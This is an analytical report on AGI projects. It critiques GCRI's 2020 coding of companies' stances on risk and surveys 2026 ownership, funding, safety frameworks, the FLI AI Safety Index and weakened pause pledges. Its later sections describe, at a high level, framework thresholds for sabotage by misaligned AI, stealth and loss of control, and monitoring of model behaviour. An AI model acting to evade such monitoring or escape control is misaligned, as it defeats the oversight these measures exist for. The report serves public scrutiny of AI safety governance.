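Most of the 2020 companies were small and private, but 12 of the 22 firms here are publicly traded, including four that went public in 2026.

Founders can outvote public shareholders at some of these companies. SpaceX warns investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Musk can decide any matter that needs shareholder approval. He holds 85.1% of the votes, according to The Korea Herald's *SpaceX IPO filing lays bare losses and Musk control*. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Brin and his co-founder Larry Page together held a majority at Alphabet as of 2025.

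Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of the company, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), but a special share gives them 50.1% of the general vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and their job is to keep the company to its public purpose. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so it may be a weaker check on the founders than it looks.

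In total, 11 people hold voting majorities at four of the leading AI companies. Their opinions about catastrophic risk probably matter more than those of the companies' millions of shareholders.

OpenAI, by contrast, is controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, whose stake in the business was worth about $130 billion in 2025, according to OpenAI's board chair in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). The business has the same mission as the foundation and is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that may weigh a public purpose against profit. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, which The Paypers expects in 2027 at the earliest.

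### What became of the 2020 projects

The two large company projects of 2020, DeepMind and OpenAI, are now among the industry's leaders. The rest of the 45 projects have mostly contributed little to its growth.

Large companies absorbed or replaced several earlier AGI projects. In 2022, Alphabet's robotics company, Intrinsic, bought Vicarious, one of the biggest AGI start-ups of 2020, for about $100 million. Some Vicarious researchers joined DeepMind. Meta moved its AGI work from CommAI to a far bigger laboratory, and Microsoft moved its own from its research division to Suleyman's team. Uber AI Labs had already closed when GCRI published its survey, and Uber has not resumed work on AGI.

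Some of the independent companies carried on with their own approaches:

- Numenta, which bases its AI on theories of the brain's cortex, passed its main long-term research to a nonprofit, the Thousand Brains Project.
- GoodAI, in Prague, has worked on AI agents with long-term memory, on video game characters and on drones.
- SingularityNET joined two other blockchain companies in 2024 to create a shared cryptocurrency named after artificial superintelligence. One of the partners, Ocean Protocol, pulled out the following year.
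- Cycorp kept developing Cyc, its huge database of common-sense facts, after its founder Doug Lenat died in 2023.

*Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online guide last updated in February 2026, provides some further evidence. Wang leads NARS, one of the academic projects on the 2020 list, and the guide includes Cyc and Numenta's cortical model among projects that are "still very active". The guide would be a weak basis for a headcount, partly because its entry on Numenta describes a product from the early 2010s.

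No one seems to have published a follow-up on the smallest companies, many of which had one or two employees and a website. Some have probably closed without announcing it, and others may still be operating without publicity.

### Why the deep-learning rule no longer works

GCRI's reasons for leaving out most deep-learning groups were sound in 2020. At the time, it was unclear whether deep learning could lead to AGI, and a university laboratory could still do work near the frontier.

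Deep learning is now the main method at nearly every firm with a serious chance of building AGI. The old rule would keep a one-person company that mentions AGI on its website and remove Mistral, and perhaps Anthropic. A firm could also stay off a regulator's list by replacing "AGI" with "advanced AI" in its public documents, without changing its research.

The older AGI research field can also distort a survey of risk, which has to count organisations. Wang's guide gives roughly equal space to each of its representative projects, and it uses a single entry, ChatGPT, for all large language models because they are so similar at that level of description. That entry covers companies with separate owners, separate goals and hundreds of billions of dollars. This approach makes sense in a guide to ideas, and Wang is right that AGI does not have to mean a language model and that researchers disagree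 about what "general" means. Some mean a system that can solve any problem a human can, while Wang's own field includes systems that could at least attempt any problem someone can describe to them.

A workable rule would be to include any firm that trains general-purpose models near the frontier, whatever it calls them, and any firm that says it is trying to build AGI and can show some research. Including every company that uses deep learning would add thousands with no interest in general AI. The narrower rule is practical because few companies can afford the training needed to compete at the frontier, so a small team could examine all of them.

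### Money and computing power

Funding is very unequal, even among the 22. OpenAI had raised more than $185 billion since 2015 by the time it filed to list, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026). Anthropic raised more than $107 billion from its November 2026 share sale and a private placement alongside it, a record according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Z.ai and MiniMax together raised roughly $1.2 billion when they listed.

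Most of this money goes on computing power. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, and about $70 billion of it falls due within 12 months. At the start of the year, OpenAI had committed to spend more than $1.4 trillion on data centres and chips, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat To OpenAI, Anthropic*. These commitments are spread over many years, so the companies may renegotiate them or fail to pay, but their size shows how much growth both firms are counting on.

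SpaceX spent about $7.7 billion on AI equipment and buildings in the first quarter of 2026, based on The Korea Herald's figures, while its AI division earned $818 million in revenue. The older technology giants can fund much of their spending from profits. In early 2026, Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion, though these totals also cover spending such as warehouses and ordinary cloud services.

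Spending is probably a better guide to capability than the staff numbers GCRI used in 2020, but it is imperfect. In January 2025, DeepSeek startled investors with a model that nearly matched the best American ones. DeepSeek said the model's final training run cost under $6 million, excluding earlier research and the price of the chips.

The richest firms also depend on one another. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at its offer price. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after their 2025 agreement. Anthropic will pay a direct competitor, SpaceX, $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use xAI's data centres, according to Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public*. Each monthly payment is about as much as Z.ai and MiniMax raised in total.

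These ties mean the firms are not entirely separate teams in a race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team cuts more corners on safety the more it would mind a rival's success. Google would lose less than most if Anthropic got to AGI first, because it owns part of Anthropic, and SpaceX earns billions by helping Anthropic compete. But the same deals let Anthropic move faster than it could alone and give its suppliers a financial reason to want it to keep going.

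## Coding what projects say about risk

To compare 72 projects, GCRI reduced websites, interviews, blog posts and papers to a few categories it could count, a method social scientists call coding. The 2020 team gave each project one of four codes for its stance on risk.

Fitzgerald and colleagues coded a project as active if it had dedicated efforts to address AGI safety, moderate if it acknowledged safety issues but had no such efforts, and dismissive if it argued that the concerns were incorrect or misguided. They coded it as unspecified if they found too little information to decide.

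Projects often fit more than one of these descriptions, but each could have only one code, so the team ranked the codes. Safety work outranks everything else, so a project that does some counts as active even if it also ridicules the concerns. Acknowledgement outranks dismissal, so a project that both admits the risk and disputes it counts as moderate. The team had in mind projects that accept some safety problems but reject the ones other people raise.

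This is a reasonable way to treat mixed views, but it means a project is coded "dismissive" only if it disputes the danger, does no safety work, and never acknowledges the danger anywhere the coders looked. The survey therefore undercounts projects that have publicly disputed the risk.

| Stance on risk | 2017, original list | 2017, recounted | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 13 (29%) | 16 (23%) | 18 (25%) |
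| Moderate | 4 (9%) | 11 (16%) | 12 (17%) |
| Dismissive | 2 (4%) | 4 (6%) | 4 (6%) |
| Unspecified | 26 (58%) | 39 (56%) | 38 (53%) |
| **All projects** | **45** | **70** | **72** |

No row changed by more than two projects between the recounted 2017 figures and those for 2020. The wider search affected the figures more than the passage of three years did. Of the 25 projects missing from the original list, only three were active on safety and seven were moderate, so the small companies Baum had missed were less likely to do safety work than the projects he had found.

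### The four dismissive projects

All four dismissive projects of 2020 belonged to private companies, and none of those companies was large.

The best known is HTM, the project of the American company Numenta. Its leader, Palm Computing founder Jeff Hawkins, wrote in 2015, "I don't see machine intelligence posing any threat to humanity." He argued that machines modelled on the brain's neocortex would not copy themselves or set off an intelligence explosion. In 2017 he suggested that humanity's survival might depend on building truly intelligent machines, because of what they could do for energy, medicine and space travel.

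Sanctuary AI, a Canadian company, wanted to build robots indistinguishable from people. Its co-founder Suzanne Gildert said in an interview that more intelligence would be a good thing. She saw AGI as a mirror for civilisation, not a threat to it. Her view is a reason to want AGI, but it doesn't explain why AGI would be safe.

Eray Özkural, who led the Turkish project Omega, was much ruder. In a 2017 post on his blog, he called AGI risk "comical" and a "schizophrenic delusion". According to the description of a podcast he appeared on, he thought that prominent safety advocates were neo-Luddites who used doom-mongering to capture research budgets and wanted to stop people they disagreed with from building AI. Even if he was right about their motives, that wouldn't show that AGI is safe.

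Cerenaut Research, an Australian company, worried about job losses, racial bias and misinformation. In a 2019 blog post, it said it wasn't worried about "paperclip maximizers", a reference to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything into them. It thought that groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might do more harm than good, because they distracted the public from harm that AI was already causing.

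So the dismissive group includes a man who thought the danger was a delusion and a company that thought other dangers were more urgent. These attitudes could lead to quite different behaviour if evidence of the danger grew. Cerenaut's position was close to that of Core AI, another Australian project, whose founder seemed more concerned about near-term risks than about AGI. But she acknowledged that future AGI carried risks, so Core AI is coded as moderate.

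The total stayed at four, but some of the projects changed. HTM was one of the two dismissive projects on Baum's original list, and the other had become inactive by 2020. The addition of Sanctuary AI, founded in 2018, kept the total at four.

None of the six very large technology firms had a dismissive project. Google's DeepMind was coded as active, Facebook's CommAI as moderate, and the projects at Baidu, Microsoft, Tencent and Uber as unspecified. In 2018, Baum wondered about the host firms instead, partly because so few projects were dismissive.

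### What the silent projects might think

Four of the 72 known projects (6%) were dismissive, meaning they publicly rejected the concern without conceding any of it. This figure covers only public statements, so it can't show how many projects rejected the concern privately.

Only 34 of the 72 projects had said or done anything about safety that the team could find. Four of those 34 were dismissive, which is 12% of the projects that took a position. Applying that figure to all 72 would assume, without strong reason, that the silent projects hold similar views to the vocal ones. A company that works on safety has good reason to advertise it, whereas one that considers the subject silly may never bring it up.

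If every unspecified project were in fact dismissive, the dismissive total would be 42 out of 72, or 58%. The true figure is almost certainly well below this ceiling, because several unspecified projects had links to people who took safety seriously. Ben Goertzel led both OpenCog, which is coded as active, and SingularityNET, which is coded as unspecified, and he presumably held the same views on AGI at both. ANSNA is also unspecified, but its creator was a research assistant to Pei Wang, whose own project, NARS, is active. AIBrain's chief scientist, Steve Omohundro, had worked on AI safety before, though not for AIBrain.

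Other projects that stated no position on risk leaned toward dismissing it. Paul Rosenbloom, who led Sigma at the University of Southern California, questioned in 2013 whether superhuman general intelligence was possible. He also explored what might follow if it was, and said he had no particular expertise on the matter. The researchers coding the projects noted the hint of dismissal but left Sigma's position as unspecified.

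The choice of denominator has an even bigger effect on the more encouraging figure, the share of projects that were active or moderate. These 30 projects made up 88% of those that took a position but only 42% of the full list. Depending on which percentage they saw, readers could conclude that nearly everyone in the field accepted the problem or that most of the field ignored it.

Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that most projects were not adequately addressing safety, though they accepted that some might be working on it in private. Their summary chart groups the silent projects with the dismissive ones as "not engaged on safety". The data support a weaker conclusion, that most projects had published nothing about safety that an outside researcher could find.

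A project's silence about safety is stronger evidence when the project publishes a lot about other things. AGI Brain, an Iranian project, had only a page on a site for sharing research, so its lack of a safety policy there means very little. Microsoft's laboratory published far more, and the team found plenty about aircraft safety but nothing about AGI safety, which is decent evidence that AGI safety wasn't a priority. Some larger projects were silent too. Nine of the 19 projects of medium size or larger were unspecified, compared with 29 of the 53 smaller ones.

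### How much evidence a code needed

The survey's appendix gives the evidence for each code, and the quality varies enormously.

The team coded AGi3, a company in Los Angeles, as moderate because of one remark by its founder, Peter Voss, who said in a 2015 video interview that AGI involved "risks and dangers". About 30 seconds earlier, he had predicted that AGI would solve many of humanity's problems, which the team used as evidence of the company's goals. The three-year window for activity didn't apply to statements about safety.

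Binary Neurons Network, a small Russian project, has the same code, although its creator, Ilya Shishkin, took a far bleaker view. He wrote that AI was certainly unsafe and would quickly see through any attempt to instil something in it. He thought humanity's only hope was that the AI would take pity on us and solve our problems as a kind of humanitarian aid.

Monad is also coded as moderate. Its founder, Jovan Williams, argued in several Quora answers about AI safety that nobody needs to think about it if AGI is properly created. The team took him to mean that a properly created AGI must be a safe one, and counted this as acknowledging the issue. That reading is generous, because he could just as well have meant that there was no issue.

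Susaro held much the same view as Monad but received a higher code. On its website, the company promised systems with "an unprecedented degree of safety", which would be almost incapable of becoming unfriendly. Its leader, Richard Loosemore, had written in 2014 that a whole class of AGI doomsday scenarios was logically incoherent and extremely implausible. Because the company said it was designing for safety, the ranking of codes made it active. In discussing their results, Fitzgerald and colleagues describe Monad and Susaro together, as companies that acknowledged possible risks but brushed them off as implausible if AGI is built correctly. The totals nevertheless count Monad with AGi3 and Susaro with DeepMind.

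The evidence for DeepMind and OpenAI is much stronger, and some of it applies to both. They had worked together on long-term safety research, including a 2017 method for training an AI on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. (Developers later used versions of this method to train chatbots.) OpenAI had also made safe AGI part of its mission and said it would try to build it directly.

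Cognitive Science & Solutions, an American start-up, is at the other extreme. The only evidence for coding it as active is a line of advertising describing its product as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable. Mauhn, a Belgian start-up that described itself as a human-level AI company focused on ethics and safety, is coded as only moderate.

The appendix cites a research paper, joint research or a named safety team for eight of the 18 active projects: AERA, DeepMind, FLOWERS, GoodAI, Leabra, LIDA, NARS and OpenAI. FLOWERS is a doubtful case because it qualified through a 2011 paper on safety when people interact with robots. For the other ten, the evidence is mostly the project's own account of its aims or design. A safe design could matter more than papers, but readers can't tell from the appendix whether a design is safe. If "active" required a paper, joint research or a named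 safety team, it would describe 11% of projects instead of 25%.

The team was also inconsistent about evidence from a project's owner. It coded CommAI as moderate because Facebook helped found the Partnership on AI, an industry group that had expressed concern about safety, though the team found no direct involvement by CommAI. It coded Maluuba, which Microsoft had bought, as moderate partly because Microsoft was also a founding partner, but it coded Microsoft's main AI laboratory as unspecified. CommAI's coding is based on what Facebook did, so it can't show whether the project and the firm disagreed.

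### Companies and universities

In 2017 Baum reported that corporate projects were more likely than academic ones to be active on safety. The 2020 team repeated this and added that academic projects in particular had done relatively little. If that were right, it would be good news about the companies, which now dominate the field.

The 2020 figures barely support a difference between companies and universities. Of the 42 projects based purely in companies, 19 (45%) were active or moderate, compared with five of the 13 (38%) based purely in universities. Recoding one more university project as active or moderate would put the universities ahead, at six of 13 (46%).

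The comparison also depends on treating a passing acknowledgement as equal to a research programme. Separating the two codes reverses the result:

| Stance on risk, 2020 | Purely corporate (42) | Purely academic (13) |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 9 (21%) | 4 (31%) |
| Moderate | 10 (24%) | 1 (8%) |
| Dismissive | 4 (10%) | 0 |
| Unspecified | 19 (45%) | 8 (62%) |

Although companies were more likely to talk about safety, universities were more likely to work on it. Five of the eight active projects with stronger evidence were wholly or partly academic, even though the list had three times as many company projects. This comparison slightly favors universities, because academics publish much of what they do and a company may keep its safety work private. The numbers are also far too small to prove that universities are more careful, but the survey gives no good reason to think that companies are.

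Stated goals distinguish the projects slightly better. Of the 20 projects whose only stated goal was to benefit humanity, 11 were active or moderate, compared with 4 of the 11 whose only stated goal was to advance knowledge. This fits the idea that people who think about what AGI will do to the world also think about what could go wrong, but it could equally mean that some organisations write fuller websites than others.

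### Testing public statements on profit

The results on goals also give a rough check on how far public statements can be trusted. The team sorted the projects' goals into six types, and a project could have goals of more than one type.

| Stated goal | What the AGI is for | 2017, original list | 2017, recounted | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian | Benefiting humanity as a whole | 19 | 33 | 38 |
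| Intellectualist | Advancing knowledge, or building AGI as an achievement in itself | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Transhumanist | Benefiting advanced biological or mechanical beings, perhaps including the AGI | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Profit | Making money for its builders | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Ecocentric | Benefiting natural ecosystems | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Animal welfare | Benefiting nonhuman animals | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Unspecified | Not enough evidence to decide | 10 | 17 | 18 |

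Twenty-six of the 45 company projects said they wanted to benefit humanity. Only three (7%) gave profit as a goal: AGi3, Curious AI in Finland and Xephor Solutions in Austria. More companies than that were almost certainly trying to make money, though a few seem to have had other priorities. GoodAI said its work wasn't about making money, and Vicarious had chosen a legal form that allowed it to put social benefit ahead of profit.

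This result follows largely from the coding rules, under which the team counted only explicit statements about goals and ignored context. Cognitive Science & Solutions had a web page on business opportunities that boasted of many ways to "monetize our technology", but the team coded its goals as unspecified. New Sapience planned to sell AGI to businesses and consumers, but the only goal the team recorded for it was humanitarian.

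The three profit codes are questionable. The survey defines the profit goal as making money for the company's owners, but Curious AI promised its customers savings and new business opportunities, and Xephor offered to make its customers leaders in innovation. If those statements are enough, many other companies should have the same code.

Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that many of the companies may have wanted profit without saying so. Similarly, a company that says nothing about risk on its website may still care a great deal about it. The goals that companies did announce were nearly all admirable, and concern for safety is also an admirable thing to announce. Some of the "active" and "moderate" codes may therefore reflect good public relations, and the survey provides no way to identify which ones.

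The 38 humanitarian projects may also agree less than their stated goals suggest. One might understand benefiting humanity as economic growth and another as greater freedom or happiness, and each might be alarmed to see the other win. Armstrong and colleagues' race model predicts that teams cut more corners when they dislike each other's goals, so the number of humanitarian projects may be less reassuring than it seems.

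### Judgement calls and missing interviews

Fitzgerald and colleagues describe their method as fundamentally interpretive. They don't report having two people code the same projects separately and compare results, so it is hard to know how often another coder would disagree.

In correcting the first survey, they changed 46 pieces of information about projects that Baum had already coded. Most of the changes came from new rules or from changes in the projects, but six fixed errors or oversights, two of them about safety. Two mistakes in 45 projects isn't many, but only two projects were coded as dismissive in 2017. One of the corrections is inconsistent. The entry for Leabra, an academic project in California, is now "active", but according to the note explaining the correction, it should have been "moderate".

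A harsher coder could easily classify more projects as dismissive. The obvious candidates are Monad, Susaro, Sigma and Intelligent Artifacts, whose founder wrote that some of the risks were real and others "pure fantasy". Reclassifying all four would double the dismissive group to eight, or 11% of the list and 23% of the projects that took a position. Open dismissal would still be a minority view, so that finding is fairly robust, much more so than the number of active projects.

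*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents and corporate disclosures, suggests some improvements. The researchers had language models code the material from written instructions and supply a quotation for every label. They compared the main model's labels with a human coder's on 100 incidents and 100 passages from company filings, had a second model recode samples, and settled disagreements by hand. Similar checks would have shown GCRI which of its codes were unreliable, but they would not have helped with projects that said nothing about risk, since there were no statements to code.

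The ranking of codes is easier to fix. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) codes research papers by recording a separate stance on each risk and each proposed remedy. A paper can endorse a risk as real and serious, contest it as overstated or a distraction, or describe it without taking a side. A similar scheme for projects would let coders record both parts of a mixed opinion. Cerenaut would be coded as contesting the risk of runaway AI and endorsing the risk of misinformation, and Susaro as contesting the doomsday scenarios and endorsing safe design as a remedy.

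The most obvious gap is the lack of interviews. The 2020 team recommended that future researchers talk to the people involved, who could at least say whether a silent project had ever discussed the subject. People may speak more freely if they are anonymous, but then their answers can't be listed in a table beside a project's name. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), for example, gave its interviewees pseudonyms and described their employers only in general terms. A spokesperson speaking on the record might just repeat the website. GCRI could have promised anonymity and published only the totals, which would have given some idea of how many of the 38 silent projects took the danger seriously, though not which ones.

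## What today's projects publish about catastrophic risk

GCRI found no published material on safety from more than half of the projects on its 2020 list. The largest American developers now publish long documents about how their models might kill thousands of people or escape human control.

The table applies GCRI's four codes to the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. Five are coded as active, four as moderate, and none as dismissive or unspecified.

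| Project | Stance on risk | Deciding document | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Active | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Active | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Active | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | April 2026 |
| Meta | Active | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 | April 2026 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Active, barely | Risk Management Framework | August 2025 |
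| Z.ai | Moderate | Chinese industry safety commitments | Updated July 2025 |
| Alibaba | Moderate | Chinese industry safety commitments | Updated July 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Moderate | Chinese industry safety commitments | Updated July 2025 |
| Mistral | Moderate | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul summit) | May 2024 |

Microsoft and Amazon would also count as active on safety by GCRI's 2020 standard, since both published safety frameworks in February 2025. Safe Superintelligence would count too, because it has promised safe design, and GCRI accepted a promise alone from Susaro.

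Some companies that behave very differently now get the same code. Anthropic and xAI are both coded "active", but Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, while the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team. xAI's code is based on a single document that describes some tests and safeguards, and a stricter coder could reasonably code the company "moderate".

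Of the companies on the list, Mistral comes closest to being dismissive. Its leaders consistently play down the risks of the most advanced AI and sometimes dismiss them, according to the Future of Life Institute. But Mistral also signed the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, in which companies promised to set limits on severe risks. Under GCRI's rules, acknowledging risk takes priority over dismissing it, so Mistral is classified as moderate because it signed.

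The three Chinese companies rate as moderate for a similar reason. They signed an industry pledge that mentions the abuse of AI in "frontier fields", which is about as much evidence as GCRI had for Facebook's CommAI in 2020. Z.ai and Alibaba also have dedicated safety teams, which might justify a rating of "active", but there is little sign that the teams work on the risk of losing control of an AI.

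### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks name a few kinds of catastrophe and describe the capabilities a model would need to contribute to each. They also list safeguards for models with those capabilities, and some specify who decides whether to go ahead.

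Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that automates research. A model crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably include the automation of research.

The policy defines "dramatically" as double the normal rate of progress. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold. Two normal years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if that gain comes in a single year. This threshold is much harder to reach than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

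If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to have five things in place:

- ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers
- complete logs of its important AI development work, which AI systems search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models
- systematic tests of whether its models have harmful tendencies
- an internal team that finds more ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them
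- public risk reports, which at least one independent expert reviews

The policy separately sets out what the whole industry should do at the same point. Every developer should be able to argue convincingly that nobody could use its models to cause a catastrophe, including its own chief executive or a hostile state that steals them. Each developer should also be able to show that its models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard. It expects to lead the industry, but says it cannot by itself guarantee that AI this advanced will be safe.

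Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether to proceed. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if their case for proceeding rests largely on how little Anthropic adds to the risk that other companies already create. The outside reviewer can publish criticisms but can't stop the company from proceeding.

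Anthropic also decides for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold, which is imprecise. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold. Anthropic (2026) admitted on its policy page that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". The July revision narrowed the second way of meeting the threshold. Anthropic won't count it as a dramatic acceleration if AI does a great deal of the research but the overall rate of progress stays level because other sources of progress are declining.

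This example is more detailed than most commitments from Anthropic's competitors, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the five. But much of the promised response is monitoring, testing and reporting. Whether Anthropic would stop depends mainly on its rivals.

### Loss of control and misuse

All five published frameworks cover misuse by people and at least some dangers from the AI itself. They differ in how directly they address loss of control and how bad an outcome has to be to count. The table uses the policy text for Anthropic and the Future of Life Institute's summaries for the others.

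| Framework | Harm it aims to prevent | Treatment of loss of control | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems | Thresholds for sabotage by misaligned AI and for automated research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Threshold for self-improvement; long-range autonomy is only a research topic | Company leadership, with advice from a safety group |
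| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", with no figure | Thresholds for stealth and for automated research | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Meta | Large-scale, devastating and possibly irreversible harm | Its own category, with two specific outcomes | Chief AI Officer or a deputy |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from misuse | Its own category, with a numerical threshold | Not specified |

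Meta's framework has changed the most. The 2025 version covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and the 2026 version added loss of control. The newer version describes a two-stage test, in which models that show certain minimum capabilities in the first stage must then attempt harder, more realistic tasks. Meta looks at whether a model is inclined to misbehave as well as whether it could.

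xAI has a number for loss of control, which sounds more rigorous than the vague wording elsewhere. But the number isn't tied to any particular scenario or safeguard. The framework also allows that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a test reveals, so a bad result need not change anything.

OpenAI covers loss of control less directly. It tracks whether an AI can improve itself, and it requires safeguards against misaligned models once they become capable enough. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic compares the 2023 and 2025 versions and welcomes the new attention to misaligned AI inside the company, which the earlier version barely mentioned. But the critic complains that OpenAI doesn't say how sure it has to be that a safeguard works, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

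### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks, especially from AI. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, from bug bounties to plans for controlling superintelligence. It also sent the nine companies a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

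| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

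These grades come from the report's scorecard, which doesn't always match its text. The text gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but the scorecard gives it a C. The C looks right, because a C+ starts at 2.3 and the scorecard rounds down elsewhere. The summary's statement that no company exceeds a C- for existential safety is true but misleading, because the best grade on the scorecard is a D+.

The grades vary among companies that GCRI codes the same way. The five companies coded as active range from a C+ to an F. One of them, xAI, scores below Z.ai and Alibaba, which are coded as moderate and have published no framework.

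The reviewers found that even the top three companies had no explicit strategy for existential safety. Those companies did better than the others in this area because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer objected to relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention", meaning that finding dangerous goals in an AI doesn't remove them.

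A low grade here doesn't show that a company is indifferent. The reviewers used an absolute standard, and nobody has yet shown how to control an AI much more capable than humans, so even a company that is very worried about the problem and spends heavily on it could get a D.

Companies also gain points in the index by cooperating with the institute. The five companies that returned its survey are the top five in the ranking. Returning the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators, and the answers gave reviewers evidence that they lacked for other companies, though more careful companies might also be more willing to answer. Z.ai, which answered, scored only 0.01 points above Alibaba, which didn't. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed the institute's own 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe.

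The panel also has strong views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, are prominent voices on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the reviewers disagreed. The ranking of the top four is probably reliable, because the gaps between them are fairly large, but the absolute grades depend a lot on who was asked.

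Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models. Mistral releases its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, so customers can adapt the models and add their own safety controls. It also sees a risk in a few companies deciding privately what is safe for everyone.

Mistral's reply has some merit, because one indicator is whether a company stops customers from training the safeguards out of its models, which is nearly impossible once the weights are public. But a company that releases weights can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. Alibaba and Z.ai also release weights, and both scored more than twice as high as Mistral. Mistral also didn't say in its reply what it would do if an open model turned out to be catastrophically dangerous after release, when it could no longer take the model back.

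### Weaker pledges to pause

The index's most important finding about attitudes is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. The texts support this, though some companies have retreated further than others.

Anthropic's change is the clearest. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company committed itself not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In a footnote, it added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the main commitment, and the current policy promises a delay in only two situations:

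- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until it can match them.

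Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a front-runner has the strongest reason to skimp on safety in such a race. Anthropic's policy more or less incorporates that result.

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and in an April revision it stressed that it remains free to pause.

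The argument is reasonable, but it applied just as well in 2023, when Anthropic first made the pledge. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* confirms that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Rivals and the public have little reason to rely on a pledge that lapses once keeping it might hurt the company.

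The early policy was also specific enough for Anthropic to identify its own violations. In 2024, the company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other rounds. The current policy relies more on "strong arguments" for safety, and it is harder to tell when a company has failed to make one. Anthropic's new safety roadmap does contain dated targets, which the company describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic met one of these targets in October 2026, nearly three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons.

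OpenAI has kept more of its pledge. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed OpenAI to developing a model further only if safeguards kept the model's risk below "critical". The current version still provides for halting development at the critical level. But OpenAI can now relax its safeguards in response to what other developers release. If it does, it must publicly acknowledge the change, show that the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are meaningful, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them, and its leaders can overrule its safety advisers.

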